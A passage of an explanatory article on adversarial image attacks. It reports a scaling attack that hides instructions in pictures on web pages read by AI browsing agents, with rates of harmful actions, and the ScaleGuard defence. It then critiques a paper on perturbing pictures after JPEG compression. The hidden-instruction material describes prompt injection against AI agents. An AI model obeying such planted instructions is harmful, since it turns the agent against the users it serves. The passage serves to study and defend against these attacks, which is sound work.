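They also put the pictures on web pages and had AI agents browse the pages. Gemini 3 Flash noticed hidden instructions on 67.67% of the pages (37.33% in the baseline) but took a related harmful action on only 4.00% (2.33% in the baseline). For GPT-4o, harmful actions rose from 1.67% to 3.67%.

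In a separate test on 100 pictures with an open-weight model, the attack worked 68% of the time without a defence and 67% to 69% of the time with area scaling, median filtering, blur or JPEG compression. Area scaling had stopped the older attack because that attack depended on a few isolated pixels. This attack probably puts its words in broad patches of light and dark, which averaging preserves. The results support Trail of Bits' advice not to rely on picking the safest scaling algorithm.

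Zhao and colleagues' own defence, ScaleGuard, compares the text that a model reads in the full-size picture with what it reads in nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three scaling algorithms each. If words that are missing at full size keep appearing in the copies, the detector rejects the picture. This is the usual disagreement check, except that the attack shows up in the copies and not in the original.

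| Attacker | Success without ScaleGuard | Success with ScaleGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Static, 70 pictures | 61.4% | 24.3% |
| Adaptive, 40 pictures | 42.5% | 15.0% |

ScaleGuard rejected none of the 110 matching clean pictures, but with so few, the actual false positive rate could still be nearly 3%. The adaptive attacker retrained against the detector for only one round, so a more persistent attacker might do better. The success rates also depend heavily on how strictly one judges whether the model has read the hidden words. Under a stricter rule, the static attack worked only 15.7% of the time without ScaleGuard and 5.7% with it.

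### Perturbing a picture after compression

JPEG compression can remove small perturbations, but only if it comes after the attack. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) compress a picture first, then perturb it and give it to the classifier without compressing it again. They argue that compression makes the classifier less certain of the right label, so the same perturbation does more damage.

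The paper's main example uses CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures sorted into 100 categories. A one-step attack lowered a classifier's accuracy to 23.4% on uncompressed pictures and 8.5% on compressed ones. The paper says it used the same attack budget throughout, but in its tables these two figures appear to come from different budgets.

The main CIFAR-100 table gives 10.03%, not 23.4%, for the attack on uncompressed pictures, with a stated budget of 0.03. A second table, which varies the budget, gives the same 10.03% at 0.06, next to the 8.46% for compressed pictures. At 0.04 it gives 22.80% for uncompressed pictures, so the 23.4% probably belongs to a smaller budget than the 8.5%. At equal budgets, the differences are much smaller:

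| Budget | Accuracy, uncompressed | Accuracy, compressed first | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.10% | 38.20% | 3.9 |
| 0.04 | 22.80% | 19.50% | 3.3 |
| 0.06 | 10.03% | 8.46% | 1.6 |
| 0.08 | 4.50% | 3.80% | 0.7 |

In these rows the gap shrinks as the budget increases, although Evans and colleagues say it grows. It does grow as a share of the accuracy on uncompressed pictures, from about 9% to 16%.

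The paper's listed default settings also allow stronger attacks on compressed pictures. The one-step attack has a budget of 0.01 on uncompressed pictures and 0.02 on compressed ones. PGD has a budget of about 0.008 and takes 5 steps on uncompressed pictures, compared with 0.02 and 10 steps on compressed ones.

The budgets used in the ImageNet tests are also unclear. The one-step attack reduced one classifier's accuracy to 15.45% on uncompressed pictures and 1.47% on compressed ones. The stated distortion for the uncompressed pictures, 14.53 decibels, corresponds to a change of about 0.19 per pixel value, nearly twenty times the default.

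A clearer comparison covers six CIFAR-100 classifiers built to resist attacks, all tested at 8/255. Compressing the pictures first lowered accuracy by a further 7 to 9 points against the one-step attack and 4 to 8 points against PGD. But the table leaves out the classifiers' accuracy on compressed pictures with no attack, and JPEG compression alone can cause mistakes. On ImageNet, compression at quality 25 lowered one classifier's accuracy from 67.28% to 54.67%. The CIFAR-100 attacks used a milder default quality of 55, but some or all of the extra drop could still come from mistakes that compression caused before the attack.

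### The proposition about the safe radius

Evans and colleagues support their explanation with a short mathematical argument. Let m be the margin, which is how far the right label's raw score exceeds the highest wrong one. Let r be the safe radius, the distance within which no change to the picture can alter the label. If C(x) is the compressed version of picture x, their Proposition 1 states that

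r ≤ m(C(x)) / (L_f · L_C)

Here L_C is the maximum rate at which the compressed picture changes as the original changes, and L_f is the maximum rate at which the classifier's scores change as the compressed picture changes. A function with such a maximum rate is called Lipschitz.

The argument they sketch leads to the opposite inequality, so the sign should be ≥. Like the CLEVER scores, it divides the margin by the fastest rate at which the margin can shrink. A margin of 6 that can shrink by at most 20 per unit of distance gives 0.3. The safe radius is at least 0.3 and could be much larger. For example, if the margin falls at the full rate for a distance of 0.1 and then levels off at 4, the label never changes.

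With the sign corrected, the formula gives a guarantee of safety. If compression reduces the margin, the guarantee weakens, but the true safe radius doesn't necessarily shrink.

The assumption about L_C also fails, because JPEG rounds its coefficients and rounding isn't Lipschitz. Two values on either side of a rounding boundary end up a full step apart, however close they were, so the rate of change has no upper limit. Away from the boundaries, small changes don't change the output, so L_C is 0 and the formula divides by zero.

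The proposition also describes changes made before compression, while the attack makes them afterwards. The guaranteed radius for the attack is therefore m(C(x)) / L_f, which does not depend on L_C. Compression shrinks this radius only if it reduces the margin, which has to be tested by experiment.

Evans and colleagues measured margins around 100 pictures. As JPEG quality fell from 95 to 10, the average margin shrank and the classifier gave the right label to fewer of the nearby pictures. But here, too, they changed each picture before compressing it. Weng and colleagues' CLEVER scores were also lower for rounded and compressed pictures. A modest effect is therefore plausible, at least for classifiers that weren't trained on compressed pictures, but the evidence for a large one is weak.

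### Who could act after compression

The paper gives social networks, messaging apps and cloud services as examples of systems that compress pictures before a model analyses them. But ordinary users upload their pictures before the compression. To attack after compression, someone would need a way to change the picture between the last compression and the model.

The easiest way is to start with a picture that is already compressed, such as a photograph from a website. The attacker perturbs it, saves it in a lossless format and sends it to a service that doesn't compress uploads. Standard attacks on ImageNet already perturb pictures after compression, because ImageNet consists of JPEG files. An attacker could also compress a picture heavily on purpose, but people might notice the lost detail, and the budget in these tests doesn't count that loss.

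An attacker could also break into a phone, a server or the software that passes decoded pictures to the model. With that access, they could often replace the whole picture, so a slightly more effective perturbation would add little.

A service can close this gap by compressing every picture immediately before the model reads it. The attacker then has to make changes that survive the compression, and the attacks that use BPDA and smooth versions of JPEG can do this.
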